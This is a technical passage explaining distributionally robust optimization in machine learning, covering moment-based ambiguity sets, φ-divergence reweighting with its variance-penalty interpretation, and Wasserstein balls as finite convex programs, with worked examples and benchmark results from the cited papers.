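This program is close to an older method, Fisher's discriminant analysis, which minimises the sum of the squares of the same two terms under the same constraint (El Ghaoui, 2002, *Robust Convex Optimization in Classification Problems*). Fisher's method, however, gives no clear way to choose b and no error bound. Lanckriet and colleagues also show that assuming Gaussian classes leads to the same w and b, because the Gaussian error also falls as s rises. The Gaussian and worst-case assumptions therefore differ only in predicted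 accuracy.

They tested the method on five benchmarks, averaging the results over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data. The table compares it with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that maximises the gap between the classes.

| Data set | Worst-case accuracy | Test accuracy | Linear SVM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
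| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% |

The classifier is competitive with other methods, but its worst-case accuracy is too low to be a useful forecast of its actual accuracy. For the diabetes data, the worst-case accuracy is below 50%. It is also not a true guarantee, because the method treats the sample means and covariances as exact.

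### Uncertain covariances and ridge penalties

Treating the sample covariances as exact can fail badly in high dimension. With 30 samples per class and 100 features, there are directions in which neither class varies in the training data. If the class means differ in such a direction, the program chooses a classifier that uses only that direction, and the computed worst-case error is zero.

Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and Jordan, in *Robust Novelty Detection with Single-Class MPM*, let the true covariance be any positive semidefinite matrix within distance δ of the estimate Σ̂, measuring distance by the square root of the sum of squared entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of size δ can raise wᵀΣ̂w by at most δ‖w‖₂², and adding δwwᵀ/‖w‖₂² does exactly that. The penalty becomes

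√(wᵀΣ̂w + δ‖w‖₂²) = √(wᵀ(Σ̂ + δI)w)

Ridge regression also adds a multiple of the identity to the covariance matrix. Here the added term follows from the ambiguity set, and δ is the largest estimation error the classifier should withstand. The problem remains a second-order cone program. *Regularized minimax probability machine* (Maldonado, Carrasco and López, 2019) instead adds a squared norm of w directly to the worst-case error rates. This makes the problem nonconvex, although the paper reports better predictions on benchmark data.

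If instead each mean may be off by up to ν standard deviations in any direction, w and b stay the same and the best s falls by ν. With s = 2.87, an uncertainty of ν = 1 raises the worst-case error from about 11% to 22%.

Lanckriet and colleagues found that δ mattered in practice. They adapted the method to novelty detection, where the training data come from one class and the task is to flag points that don't belong to it. The detector wrongly flagged far too many normal points with δ = 0, but was competitive with SVMs when they chose δ by cross-validation.

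The same calculation gives ridge regression for the squared loss. In the running example, if the means are fixed but the covariance matrix of (x, y) can lie anywhere within δ of the estimate, the worst-case squared loss is the training loss plus δ(1 + w²), so δ = 1 gives the same slope of 1 as the earlier w² penalty. With a 2-Wasserstein ball, the penalty on the squared loss also depends on a norm of w, but has a slightly different form.

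### What the moments leave out

The main objection to moment sets is that very different distributions can have the same mean and variance. The five residuals share theirs with a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, a Poisson distribution with mean 2, and the worst distribution on ±√6. More data do not help. If residuals really are equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, a million of them give the moments almost exactly, but the set still contains the distribution on ±√6, even though no residual in the data is negative. The worst-case loss stays near 2.449, while the true loss is 2.

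The Delage–Ye set has the same limitation. As N grows, γ₁ can shrink to 0 and γ₂ to 1, but the set then approaches the set of all distributions with the true mean and at most the true covariance, not the true distribution alone. In 2011 Delage listed as an open question whether tractable DRO could be made consistent, meaning that its solutions approach the best ones under the true distribution as data accumulate. Later methods achieved this by using neighbourhoods of the empirical distribution.

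Fixing more moments excludes some of these distributions but may not lower the worst-case loss. The third moment, E[e³], is 20 for the samples and 12 for the distribution on ±√6, so fixing it at 20 removes that distribution from the set. The worst-case loss nevertheless remains √6, because a tiny probability at a very distant point can supply the missing 8 with almost no effect on the mean and variance. The loss falls only when we also fix the fourth moment. Fixing more moments also makes the computation harder. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Moment Ambiguity Sets* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact semidefinite description for a single random variable, but for several variables it generally needs a sequence of increasingly large approximations.

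Another remedy is to restrict the shape of the distributions. In *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities*, de Klerk, Kuhn and Postek (2018) argue that requiring a single peak is not enough, because the worst-case distributions then lie on line segments that start at the peak. They instead allow only polynomial densities of limited degree, which also leads to semidefinite programs. As the degree grows, however, the worst-case densities approach the original discrete distributions.

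The size of a moment-based program need not depend on N, because the samples enter only through μ̂ and Σ̂, which take one pass over the data to compute. With d = 20 and two affine pieces, the inner problem has 231 variables and two 21 × 21 matrix inequalities for any N. It also avoids the d-dimensional integral usually required to compute an expected loss under a known continuous distribution. The bottleneck is the dimension, since d = 1,000 gives 501,501 variables. *Optimized Dimensionality Reduction for Moment-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) therefore uses the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the covariance matrix to work with a smaller program. The minimax probability machine has no matrix variables, and an interior-point method solves it in on the order of d³ operations once the moments are available.

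Moment sets also suit problems where the user has only means and covariances. A hospital might publish these for its patients' measurements but keep the records private. The user then has no samples to reweight or move, and every distribution with those moments is consistent with what the user knows.

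## Sets that reweight the data, and the variance penalty they produce

When the individual samples are available, we can describe nearby distributions by changing the samples' weights. Replace the equal weights 1/N with nonnegative weights q₁, …, q_N that sum to 1, and let tᵢ = N·qᵢ. The ratio tᵢ is 1 if sample i keeps its weight, 2 if the weight doubles and 0 if the sample drops out. A φ-divergence is the average of φ(tᵢ), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The ambiguity set, a ball of radius r around the empirical distribution, contains all weights with

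(1/N) · Σᵢ φ(N·qᵢ) ≤ r

The choice of φ determines which changes to the weights increase the divergence most. Four choices cover most uses in machine learning. We use their convex conjugates below, setting φ(t) = ∞ for t < 0.

| Divergence | φ(t) for t ≥ 0 | φ*(s) |
|---|---|---|
| χ² | (t − 1)² | s + s²/4 if s ≥ −2, otherwise −1 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | t log t − t + 1 | eˢ − 1 |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | max(s, −1/2) if s ≤ 1/2, otherwise ∞ |
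| Weight cap | 0 if t ≤ 1/α, otherwise ∞ | max(s, 0)/α |

In the running example with slope 2, the absolute losses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The χ² ball with r = 0.02 contains the weights 0.16, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24. Their ratios t to the uniform weight 0.2 are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so the average of (t − 1)² is 0.02. The mean loss under these weights is 2.2, up from 2.

### Only the observed samples count

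Every distribution in such a ball has all its mass on the training samples. The worst-case loss in the example therefore cannot exceed 4, the largest loss in the data, however large the radius. Nor does the ball protect against inputs unlike any in the training set. If the true distribution has a density, the ball does not contain it at any radius, so a bound on the true loss needs a separate statistical argument.

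With χ² and KL, the restriction to the samples is automatic, because φ grows faster than linearly and any mass elsewhere makes the divergence infinite. With total variation, moving a probability of 0.1 to a new point adds only 0.1 to the distance, so a ball of that radius has an infinite worst-case loss if the loss is unbounded. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation therefore explicitly requires the mass to stay where the nominal distribution has some. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and their co-authors introduced this restricted form in 2013.

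### A dual with two extra variables

Write ℓᵢ for the loss of a fixed model on sample i. The inner problem maximises the average of tᵢℓᵢ over nonnegative ratios whose average is 1 and for which the average of φ(tᵢ) is at most r. We attach a number λ₀ to the equation and a number λ ≥ 0 to the inequality. Every set of weights in the ball then satisfies

(1/N) · Σᵢ tᵢℓᵢ ≤ λ₀ + λr + (1/N) · Σᵢ [tᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ₀) − λφ(tᵢ)]

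because the right-hand side exceeds the left by λ times the unused part of the radius. Each bracket involves only one sample, and for λ > 0 its largest value over tᵢ ≥ 0 is λφ*((ℓᵢ − λ₀)/λ). The best bound of this kind is

inf over λ₀ and λ ≥ 0 of { λ₀ + λr + (1/N) · Σᵢ λφ*((ℓᵢ − λ₀)/λ) }

where the last term at λ = 0 means its limit. If r is positive, the bound equals the worst-case loss, since equal weights satisfy the divergence constraint with room to spare. In the χ² example, λ₀ = 2 and λ = 5 give 2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.2, so no weights in the ball do worse than the ones above.

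The formula replaces a search over N weights with a search over two numbers. It also holds for nominal distributions with infinitely many possible outcomes, with an expectation in place of the average. *Distributionally Robust Variance Minimization* (Birrell, 2020) extends it to the worst case of an expected cost plus a variance, which gives a convex problem in three numbers.

### Any convex loss will do

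We train the model by minimising over w, λ₀ and λ together. This problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in w. For fixed ratios tᵢ ≥ 0, the right-hand side of the inequality above is then jointly convex in w, λ₀ and λ, and so is its supremum over the ratios.

The argument places no conditions on how the loss depends on the data. With moment sets, we had to maximise over every possible data point, which required concave pieces or quadratic structure. Here the data enter only through N loss values. For example, the inputs could be images that a fixed program converts into features, however irregular that program is. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, contrast this with Wasserstein sets, for which tractable formulations were known only under stringent conditions on the loss as a function of the data.

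For the χ² divergence, we can minimise over λ by hand. Substituting η = λ₀ − 2λ leaves

worst-case loss = min over η of { η + √(1 + r) · √( (1/N) · Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − η)² ) }

The second square root is a Euclidean length divided by √N, so with the absolute loss of a linear model the problem is a second-order cone program. For the five samples it has eight variables: w, η, one for the length and five for the terms max(0, ℓᵢ − η). It has fifteen linear inequalities and one cone constraint.

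### Exponential weights and the worst 40%

For the KL divergence, the best λ₀ has a formula. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ₀ = λ log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ)), and the dual becomes

inf over λ > 0 of { λr + λ log( (1/N) · Σᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) ) }

The second term, called a "log-mean-exp", moves smoothly from near the largest loss when λ is small to near the mean loss when λ is large. When the minimum is at a positive λ, the worst distribution gives each sample a weight proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/λ). In the running example with r = 0.01, the best λ is about 10 and the weights are about 0.162, 0.179, 0.198, 0.219 and 0.242. The worst-case loss is again about 2.2.

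The weight cap is free until a sample's weight reaches 1/(αN), and forbids anything beyond. The radius then has no effect, and the dual reduces to

min over λ₀ of { λ₀ + (1/(αN)) · Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − λ₀) }

This quantity is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance equal to the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the distribution. With α = 0.4, no sample's weight can exceed 0.5, so the worst distribution puts half its mass on each of the two largest losses. The worst-case loss is then the mean of the worst 40%, (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Setting λ₀ = 3 gives the same value, 3 + 1/2 = 3.5. For a linear model with the absolute loss, minimising the CVaR is a linear program.

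### Where the variance comes from

In the χ² example the worst-case loss exceeds the training loss by 0.2, which is also √(r·variance) = √(0.02 × 2). The proof by Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, shows why. Write tᵢ = 1 + dᵢ, so that the changes dᵢ average to zero and the average of dᵢ² is at most r. Let m be the mean loss and σ the standard deviation of the losses. Reweighting raises the mean loss by

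(1/N) · Σᵢ dᵢ(ℓᵢ − m) ≤ √r · σ

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal when dᵢ = √r · (ℓᵢ − m)/σ, that is, when each weight changes in proportion to how far the sample's loss is from the mean.

The only obstacle is that no weight may become negative. The sample with the lowest loss is the first to reach zero, so the formula

worst-case loss = mean + √(r · variance)

is exact if and only if r ≤ σ²/(m − lowest loss)². For the five samples the limit is 2/2² = 0.5. At r = 0.5 the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the worst-case loss is 3. Beyond that the formula is only an upper bound. At r = 4 it gives 4.83, more than any loss in the data, while the true worst case is 4.

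Duchi and Namkoong prove that if all losses lie in a range of length M, the formula overshoots by at most M·r. The penalty is of order √r, so when r is small, the overshoot is small relative to the penalty. When r shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the variance does not vanish, the formula becomes exact with high probability as data accumulate.

For other smooth divergences the formula holds approximately. A small radius keeps most ratios near 1, where any smooth φ resembles a parabola. Kuhn and colleagues show that if φ is scaled to have second derivative 2 at t = 1, like (t − 1)², then for bounded losses

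worst-case loss = mean + √(r · variance) + terms smaller than √r

The KL function has second derivative 1 at t = 1, so near that point it is about (t − 1)²/2. A KL ball of radius r therefore resembles a χ² ball of radius 2r, and the penalty is √(2r · variance). This is why KL with r = 0.01 and χ² with r = 0.02 gave nearly the same answer. When the loss is linear in the data and the nominal distribution is Gaussian, the KL penalty formula is exact.

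Duchi and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the expansion holds uniformly over w. Uniformity matters because an approximation that holds only at each fixed w could have a large error at the w that training selects. They also extend the expansion to dependent samples, such as successive states of a process whose later states soon become nearly independent of earlier ones, and show how to choose r so that the optimal value is a confidence bound.

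Total variation has a kink at t = 1 and produces a different penalty. For r up to 1/N, the worst distribution moves probability r from the sample with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. The penalty is therefore r times the range of the losses. For the five samples with r = 0.2, it is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

### What the penalty does to the fitted slope

The slopes from 1 to 2 tie under ERM with the absolute loss, at a mean loss of 2, but their losses have different variances. The variance for a slope w in this range is 2w² − 6w + 6, which is lowest at w = 1.5. Minimising the worst-case loss over the χ² ball with r = 0.02 therefore gives a slope of 1.5, with a worst-case loss of 2 + √(0.02 × 1.5) ≈ 2.17. The individual losses at this slope are 0.5, 0.5, 3, 3 and 3.

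The variance penalty depends on w only through the losses, and does not pull w towards zero as a norm penalty does. Duchi and Namkoong point out that an invertible linear change of the inputs therefore leaves the trained model's predictions the same. With a norm penalty, such a change can alter the predictions. If we record a length in centimetres instead of metres, the same predictions need a weight 100 times smaller, and the penalty on that weight almost disappears.

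### A convex substitute for the variance

Statisticians had reasons to penalise variance before DRO offered a way to do it. For bounded losses, the gap between a model's true loss and its training loss is typically of order √(variance/N), so the training loss estimates the true loss more reliably when the variance is small. In 2009, Maurer and Pontil proposed minimising the training loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the loss divided by √N. They proved that this can approach the best possible loss faster than ERM, but noted that it was unclear how to solve the minimisation problem.

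The standard deviation of a convex loss is generally not convex. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the loss |θ − x|, where x is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. At θ = 0 the mean loss is 1.2 and the variance 0.56, so the mean plus one standard deviation is 1.948. At θ = ±0.1 this sum is only 1.942, so it is not convex in θ. In higher dimensions such non-convexity can create many local minima, and Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof by Ahmed that even simple problems with a mean–variance objective are NP-hard when the loss is convex in the decision.

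The χ² worst case is convex at every radius, and it equals or is less than the mean plus √r standard deviations. In the example just given, the two are equal at θ = 0 only for r up to 0.56/1.2² ≈ 0.39, so they differ at r = 1, where the dip occurs. DRO therefore replaces the objective of the NP-hard problem with a convex one that is nearly the same for small r, and doesn't solve the original problem.

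At large r the replacement is also the more sensible objective, because a penalty on the standard deviation can favour a model with larger losses. Suppose that on two samples one model has losses (4, 4) and another has losses (0, 4), so the second is never worse. The first model's losses have mean 4 and standard deviation 0, and the second's have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. If the objective is the mean plus c times the standard deviation, the first model scores 4 and the second scores 2 + 2c, so minimising it selects the first model whenever c is above 1.

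The worst-case loss does not have this problem. If one model's loss is no higher than another's on every sample, its mean loss is no higher under any set of weights, so its worst case is no higher either. For losses (0, 4), the χ² worst case reaches 4 at r = 1, when all the weight is on the second sample, and stays at 4 for larger r.

### A faster rate, under conditions

Duchi and Namkoong's main theorem turns the variance penalty into a guarantee about new data. One version assumes that the loss depends on the data through a linear score with d parameters and always lies between 0 and M. Their radius has a different scaling; in the notation used here, r must be between about 45/N and 2. Let ŵ minimise the χ² worst-case loss, and let L(w) and V(w) be the true mean and variance of the loss at w. Then

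L(ŵ) ≤ inf over w of { L(w) + 2√(r · V(w)) } + 5.5 · M · r

with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(c₁ d log N − c₂ rN/2), where c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. For this probability to be close to 1, r must be of order d·log N/N. The theorem also bounds L(ŵ) by the worst-case loss of ŵ plus a term of order M·r. The worst-case loss is thus nearly an upper bound on the true loss, even though the ball may not contain the true distribution.

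If the best model's loss has almost no variance, the square-root term is close to zero, and the trained model comes within order d·log N/N of the best possible loss. Without further assumptions, the guarantee for ERM is only of order 1/√N, but ERM also achieves the faster rate when some model has zero loss. The theorem therefore improves on the guarantees for ERM mainly when the best model has nearly the same loss on every data point and that loss is not close to zero. This is unusual in noisy data.

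Duchi and Namkoong construct a case where ERM can do worse than the robust estimate. The task is to estimate the median of x, which is 0 with probability 1/√N and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|. Subtracting |x| does not affect ERM, but it makes the loss at the true median, θ = 0, zero for every x. ERM picks 1 or −1 whenever more than half the samples equal that value, and for N ≥ 20 it has an excess loss of at least 1/√N with probability at least 0.088. The robust estimate has an excess loss of at most 45·log N/N with probability at least 1 − 4/N.

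The paper calls the example "admittedly contrived", and the constants are large. Any estimate between −1 and 1 has an excess loss of at most 1/√N here, so the bound of 45·log N/N is informative only once N exceeds about 330,000.

The variance penalty can also make the estimate worse. In smooth problems with a unique best w, and with r proportional to 1/N, the robust estimate has the same random error as ERM in large samples, but it also has a bias of order 1/√N towards parameters with a less variable loss. This bias is zero for least squares when the linear model is correct and the noise is Gaussian, but ERM is already essentially optimal in that case.

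### The first experiments

Duchi and Namkoong trained their models with gradient descent. For the current w, they found the worst weights in roughly N log N steps, then used those weights to average the samples' gradients.

The first experiment was a simulation that the paper itself describes as favouring the robust method. The loss was a quadratic in 50 parameters plus a random linear term that vanished at the best parameters, so the loss had zero variance there. Over 1,200 repetitions with 100 samples and moderate noise, the average excess loss was 0.042 for ERM and 0.008 for the robust method. With 500 samples, ERM still had an excess loss of 0.008, while the robust method found the optimum almost exactly.

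The next test was to predict which of 6,590 amino acid sequences an HIV enzyme would cut. Only 1,360 were positive. The models were logistic regressions on 50,960 features, with the sum of the absolute weights capped at 100. The table gives averages over 50 random splits into 90% training and 10% test data, with the radius converted to the scale used here.

| Radius r | Test logistic loss | Test error, all | Test error, rare class | Test error, common class |
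|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 0.034 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 0.34 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 3.4 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

Errors on the rare class fell by about a fifth, with little change on the common class. ERM does well on the common class at the expense of the rare one. The rare class's high losses add to the variance, so the worst distribution gives those samples more weight. Duchi and Namkoong could not explain why the average logistic loss rose even though classification improved. Each test set had only 659 sequences, so the results varied considerably between splits. The lowest error came at r = 3.4, far outside the small-radius regime where theory guarantees that the worst case behaves like a variance penalty.

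The paper also compares the method with limiting the sum of the absolute values of the model's weights, their Euclidean norm, or a combination of the two. The models with these limits did poorly when the limit was tight, whereas the robust method had a low error at every radius tested.

The largest test used 804,414 Reuters news articles in four overlapping categories, with a tenth for training and the rest for testing. Economics was the rarest category, with about 15% of the articles. ERM found 67.6% of the economics articles, and the robust method found 76.8% at r ≈ 2.5. Precision, the share of articles classified as economics that belonged there, fell from 89.0% to 86.6%. At r ≈ 25 the robust method found 79.7% of the economics articles, but precision fell to 74.8%.

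In both data sets, ERM did badly on a rare class, and the comparisons did not include the obvious alternative of ordinary training with extra weight on that class. Later work found that reweighting can leave a trained classifier unchanged. Methods for neural networks often reweight whole groups of samples instead of individual ones.

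## Sets that move the data: Wasserstein balls as finite convex programs

Reweighting the samples only changes the probabilities of inputs already in the training set. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with new inputs, because it allows the samples' probability mass to move. The radius limits the average distance the mass moves, so a small share of it can move far.

### The cost of moving mass

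Think of two distributions as two piles of dirt with the same total mass. The p-Wasserstein distance between them comes from the cheapest way of turning one pile into the other, when moving a unit of mass from z to z′ costs ‖z − z′‖^p:

W_p(Q, Q′) = ( inf over π of ∫ ‖z − z′‖^p dπ(z, z′) )^(1/p)

The transport plan π is a joint distribution of z and z′ that gives the mass moved from each point in Q to each point in Q′. Monge first studied this transport problem in 1781, and Kantorovich formalised it in 1942.

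The ambiguity set of radius ρ contains every distribution on S whose distance from the empirical distribution is at most ρ. A transport plan from N samples gives each sample i a distribution Qᵢ of destinations for its mass of 1/N. The ball therefore consists of all averages Q = (1/N) · Σᵢ Qᵢ with

(1/N) · Σᵢ ∫ ‖z − zᵢ‖^p dQᵢ(z) ≤ ρ^p

Some of these distributions have densities, since even a small budget is enough to smear each sample over a region.

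An example by Gao and Kleywegt shows why distance matters. A camera loses some contrast, so the histogram of grey levels it records is a squeezed version of the true one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded histogram and the true one is 5.05, but it is only 2.33 between the recorded histogram and that of an image too dark to show much detail. Any Kullback–Leibler ball around the recorded histogram that contains the true one therefore also contains the dark one. The corresponding 1-Wasserstein distances are 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one. The divergence compares histograms level by level and doesn't account for grey level 10 being closer to 12 than to 200.

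The user decides what counts as a cheap move. If two input features each change by 1, the cost is 2 when the norm adds up absolute changes, √2 when it is Euclidean, and 1 when only the largest change counts. In regression, a common cost for moving both inputs and outputs is

‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|

where κ is the label-moving cost. With κ = ∞, only inputs can move, and every distribution in the ball has exactly the outputs of the training set. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this model counterintuitive, because it assumes that every future output is one already recorded in the training data.

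A larger exponent p penalises long moves more heavily. Moving a mass of 1/n over a distance n adds 1 to the p-th power of the Wasserstein distance if p = 1, but n if p = 2. For a given radius ρ the ball therefore shrinks as p grows, and when p = ∞ no mass may move further than ρ. Gao and Kleywegt show that the worst-case loss is infinite at any positive radius if the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance. For the squared loss on unbounded data, p must therefore be at least 2. We use p = 1 below unless stated otherwise.

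### A price on transport

The Wasserstein dual replaces the search over distributions with a search over one number λ:

worst-case loss = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + (1/N) · Σᵢ sup over z in S of [ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖^p] }

Kuhn and colleagues describe DRO as a game in which a fictitious adversary chooses the distribution after seeing the model. In this game, λ is a penalty per unit of transport cost. The supremum is the highest value of the loss minus this penalty that the adversary can reach by moving sample i. The term λρ^p is the penalty for using the whole transport budget. If λ is too low, the adversary's best moves exceed the budget, and the right-hand side overstates the worst case. Minimising over λ finds the penalty at which the two sides are equal.

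The formula is convenient because using it doesn't require checking whether a particular distribution is in the ball, which can be very hard. Kuhn and colleagues note that computing the Wasserstein distance between the uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution with two atoms is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

Take the five samples with slope 2 and the absolute loss. Let κ = ∞, confine the inputs to [−2, 2] and set ρ = 3. For each sample, the loss minus λ times the distance is convex in the input on either side of the sample. Its maximum is therefore at −2, at 2 or at the sample itself. Comparing these three points for each sample gives the average of the suprema:

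| Price λ | Average of the suprema |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6.4 − 2.4λ |
| 1 to 2 | 6 − 2λ |
| 2 or more | 2 |

Adding 3λ gives a function that increases from λ = 0 onwards, so the best price is 0 and the worst-case loss is 6.4. These moves attain it:

| Sample | Output | Input moves | Distance | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 to −2 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 to 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
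| 3 | 6 | 2 to −2 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 to −2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | stays at −2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | | 2.4 | 2 | 6.4 |

The dual multiplier is zero because moving every sample to the input with the highest loss takes an average distance of 2.4, which is less than the radius allows.

### What the limits on the inputs change

A simpler formula ignores the limits on the inputs. Moving an input by one unit changes the loss by at most 2, and the average move is at most 3, so the worst-case loss is at most 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. This bound is the training loss plus a norm penalty, and here it is 1.6 too high. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove that for convex losses such a formula is exact when the data can move anywhere, and an upper bound otherwise.

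The formula is exact up to radius ρ = 2, because the adversary can use the whole budget on moves that raise the loss at the full rate of 2. The worst-case loss in this range is 2 + 2ρ. Beyond it, the only useful move left takes sample 2 from one end of the interval to the other, which raises its loss by 2 over two additional units of distance. The worst-case loss therefore rises at rate 1 until it reaches 6.4 at ρ = 2.4, then stays constant. The optimal values of λ are these three rates: 2, 1 and 0.

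The limits can also matter at small radii. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with a single sample at 0 and the loss max(0, z − 1). If z can be any number, the worst-case loss is ρ, which the adversary approaches by moving less and less mass further and further away. If z cannot exceed 2 and ρ is below 2, the adversary does best by moving a mass of ρ/2 to the point 2. The worst-case loss is then ρ/2, which is half the unrestricted value however small ρ is.

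In the running example, the radius the adversary needs to reach 6.4 depends on the exponent p. The moves in the table need a radius of 2.4 for p = 1 and about 2.76 for p = 2. For p = ∞ they need a radius of 4, because sample 3 has to cross the whole interval.

### From a maximum to finitely many constraints

With one input, we could find each supremum by checking three points. For more inputs, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn again assume that S is closed and convex and that the loss is the largest of J concave functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_J. As with moment sets, there is one condition per piece: sᵢ ≥ ℓⱼ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ for every z in S, where sᵢ is a new variable for sample i. Only the distance needs a new argument, which for p = 1 has two steps:

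1. Write λ‖z − zᵢ‖ as the largest value of v·(z − zᵢ) over all vectors v with dual norm at most λ. The condition becomes that sᵢ is at least the supremum over z of the minimum over v of ℓⱼ(z) − v·(z − zᵢ).
2. Exchange the supremum and the minimum. A minimax theorem permits this because the expression is concave in z and linear in v, and v ranges over a closed and bounded set. It is now enough to find one suitable v for each sample and piece.

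Conjugates then replace the remaining supremum over z as before, with σ(t) again the largest inner product t·z over z in S. The result is the finite convex program

minimise over λ, sᵢ, vᵢⱼ, tᵢⱼ: λρ + (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

subject to (−ℓⱼ)*(−vᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ) + σ(tᵢⱼ) + vᵢⱼ·zᵢ ≤ sᵢ and ‖vᵢⱼ‖\_* ≤ λ for all i and j

If the pieces are not concave, the exchange in step 2 can only raise the value, so the program still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For p = 2, an added term ‖vᵢⱼ‖\_*²/(4λ) on the left-hand side of the first constraint replaces the limit on the dual norm.

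### The program for linear regression

Suppose a linear model with d inputs has the loss L(w·x − y), where L(t) is the largest of J affine functions aⱼt + bⱼ. For the absolute loss, J = 2, the slopes aⱼ are 1 and −1, and both bⱼ are 0. An affine piece has a conjugate that is finite at only one point, which fixes tᵢⱼ and removes it from the program. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain

minimise over w, λ, sᵢ, vᵢⱼ, uᵢⱼ: λρ + (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ

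subject to, for all i and j,

σ(aⱼw − vᵢⱼ, −aⱼ − uᵢⱼ) + bⱼ + vᵢⱼ·xᵢ + uᵢⱼyᵢ ≤ sᵢ

‖(vᵢⱼ, uᵢⱼ)‖\_* ≤ λ

| Variable | Entries in total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| w | d | Parameters of the model |
| λ | 1 | Price of transport |
| sᵢ | N | Highest loss from moving sample i, net of transport |
| vᵢⱼ | NJd | Input part of the linear function that replaces the distance |
| uᵢⱼ | NJ | Output part of the same function |

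The program has d + 1 + N + NJ(d + 1) variables and 2NJ constraints. With 1,000 samples, 20 inputs and the absolute loss, that is 43,021 variables and 4,000 constraints, whereas ERM needs 1,020 variables and 2,000 constraints. The number of variables grows linearly in each of N, J and d, and does not depend on the radius. Once w and λ are fixed, the constraints for different samples share no variables, so a computer can process the samples in parallel.

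For the cost ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|, where κ weights label changes, the dual-norm bound in the second constraint becomes ‖vᵢⱼ‖\_* ≤ λ and |uᵢⱼ| ≤ κλ. When κ = ∞, the limit on uᵢⱼ disappears.

The program is only practical if σ is easy to compute. If S is a polyhedron, described by inequalities Cz ≤ h, linear programming duality turns σ into a minimum over a vector of nonnegative multipliers. The constraints become

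bⱼ + aⱼ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ) + γᵢⱼ·(h − Czᵢ) ≤ sᵢ

‖aⱼ(w, −1) − Cᵀγᵢⱼ‖\_* ≤ λ

with γᵢⱼ ≥ 0. The vector h − Czᵢ measures how far sample i is from each boundary of S. A positive multiplier lets λ be smaller than the steepest slope of the loss, but at a charge proportional to the remaining room. If all multipliers are zero, λ must cover the full slope, which gives the simpler formula with the norm penalty.

This version is a linear program if the norm on the data is the sum of absolute values or the largest absolute value, because linear inequalities can describe both dual norms. With the Euclidean norm, it is a second-order cone program.

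For the five samples with inputs in [−2, 2] and κ = ∞, the linear program has 27 variables: w, λ, five sᵢ and two multipliers for each of the ten pairs of sample and piece. With w = 2 and λ = 0, the constraints reduce to sᵢ ≥ 4 + |yᵢ|, which gives the five losses 6, 5, 10, 7 and 4 in the table above. For a general slope w, the worst-case loss at ρ = 3 is 2.4 + 2|w|, so the minimum is at w = 0. A radius of 3 is very large, since it lets the samples move an average of three quarters of the interval's length.

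The number of pieces can itself become a problem. In a newsvendor problem with ten products, the total cost is a sum of ten two-piece terms, and writing it as a single maximum takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this when each term depends on a separate part of the data and the norm adds up the distances in those parts. The suprema can then be taken separately for each term, so twenty pieces per sample are enough.

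### Splitting and shifting the samples

The program above gives the worst-case loss but not the distribution behind it. Taking the dual once more produces a convex program that does. For p = 1 it is

maximise over αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and θᵢⱼ: (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ℓⱼ(zᵢ + θᵢⱼ/αᵢⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1 for every i

(1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖θᵢⱼ‖ ≤ ρ

zᵢ + θᵢⱼ/αᵢⱼ in S for all i and j

Each sample i splits into at most J parts. Part j carries a share αᵢⱼ of the sample and moves by θᵢⱼ/αᵢⱼ, so θᵢⱼ is the share times its displacement. The transport cost is convex and the expected loss is concave in αᵢⱼ and θᵢⱼ, but not in the atoms' weights and positions.

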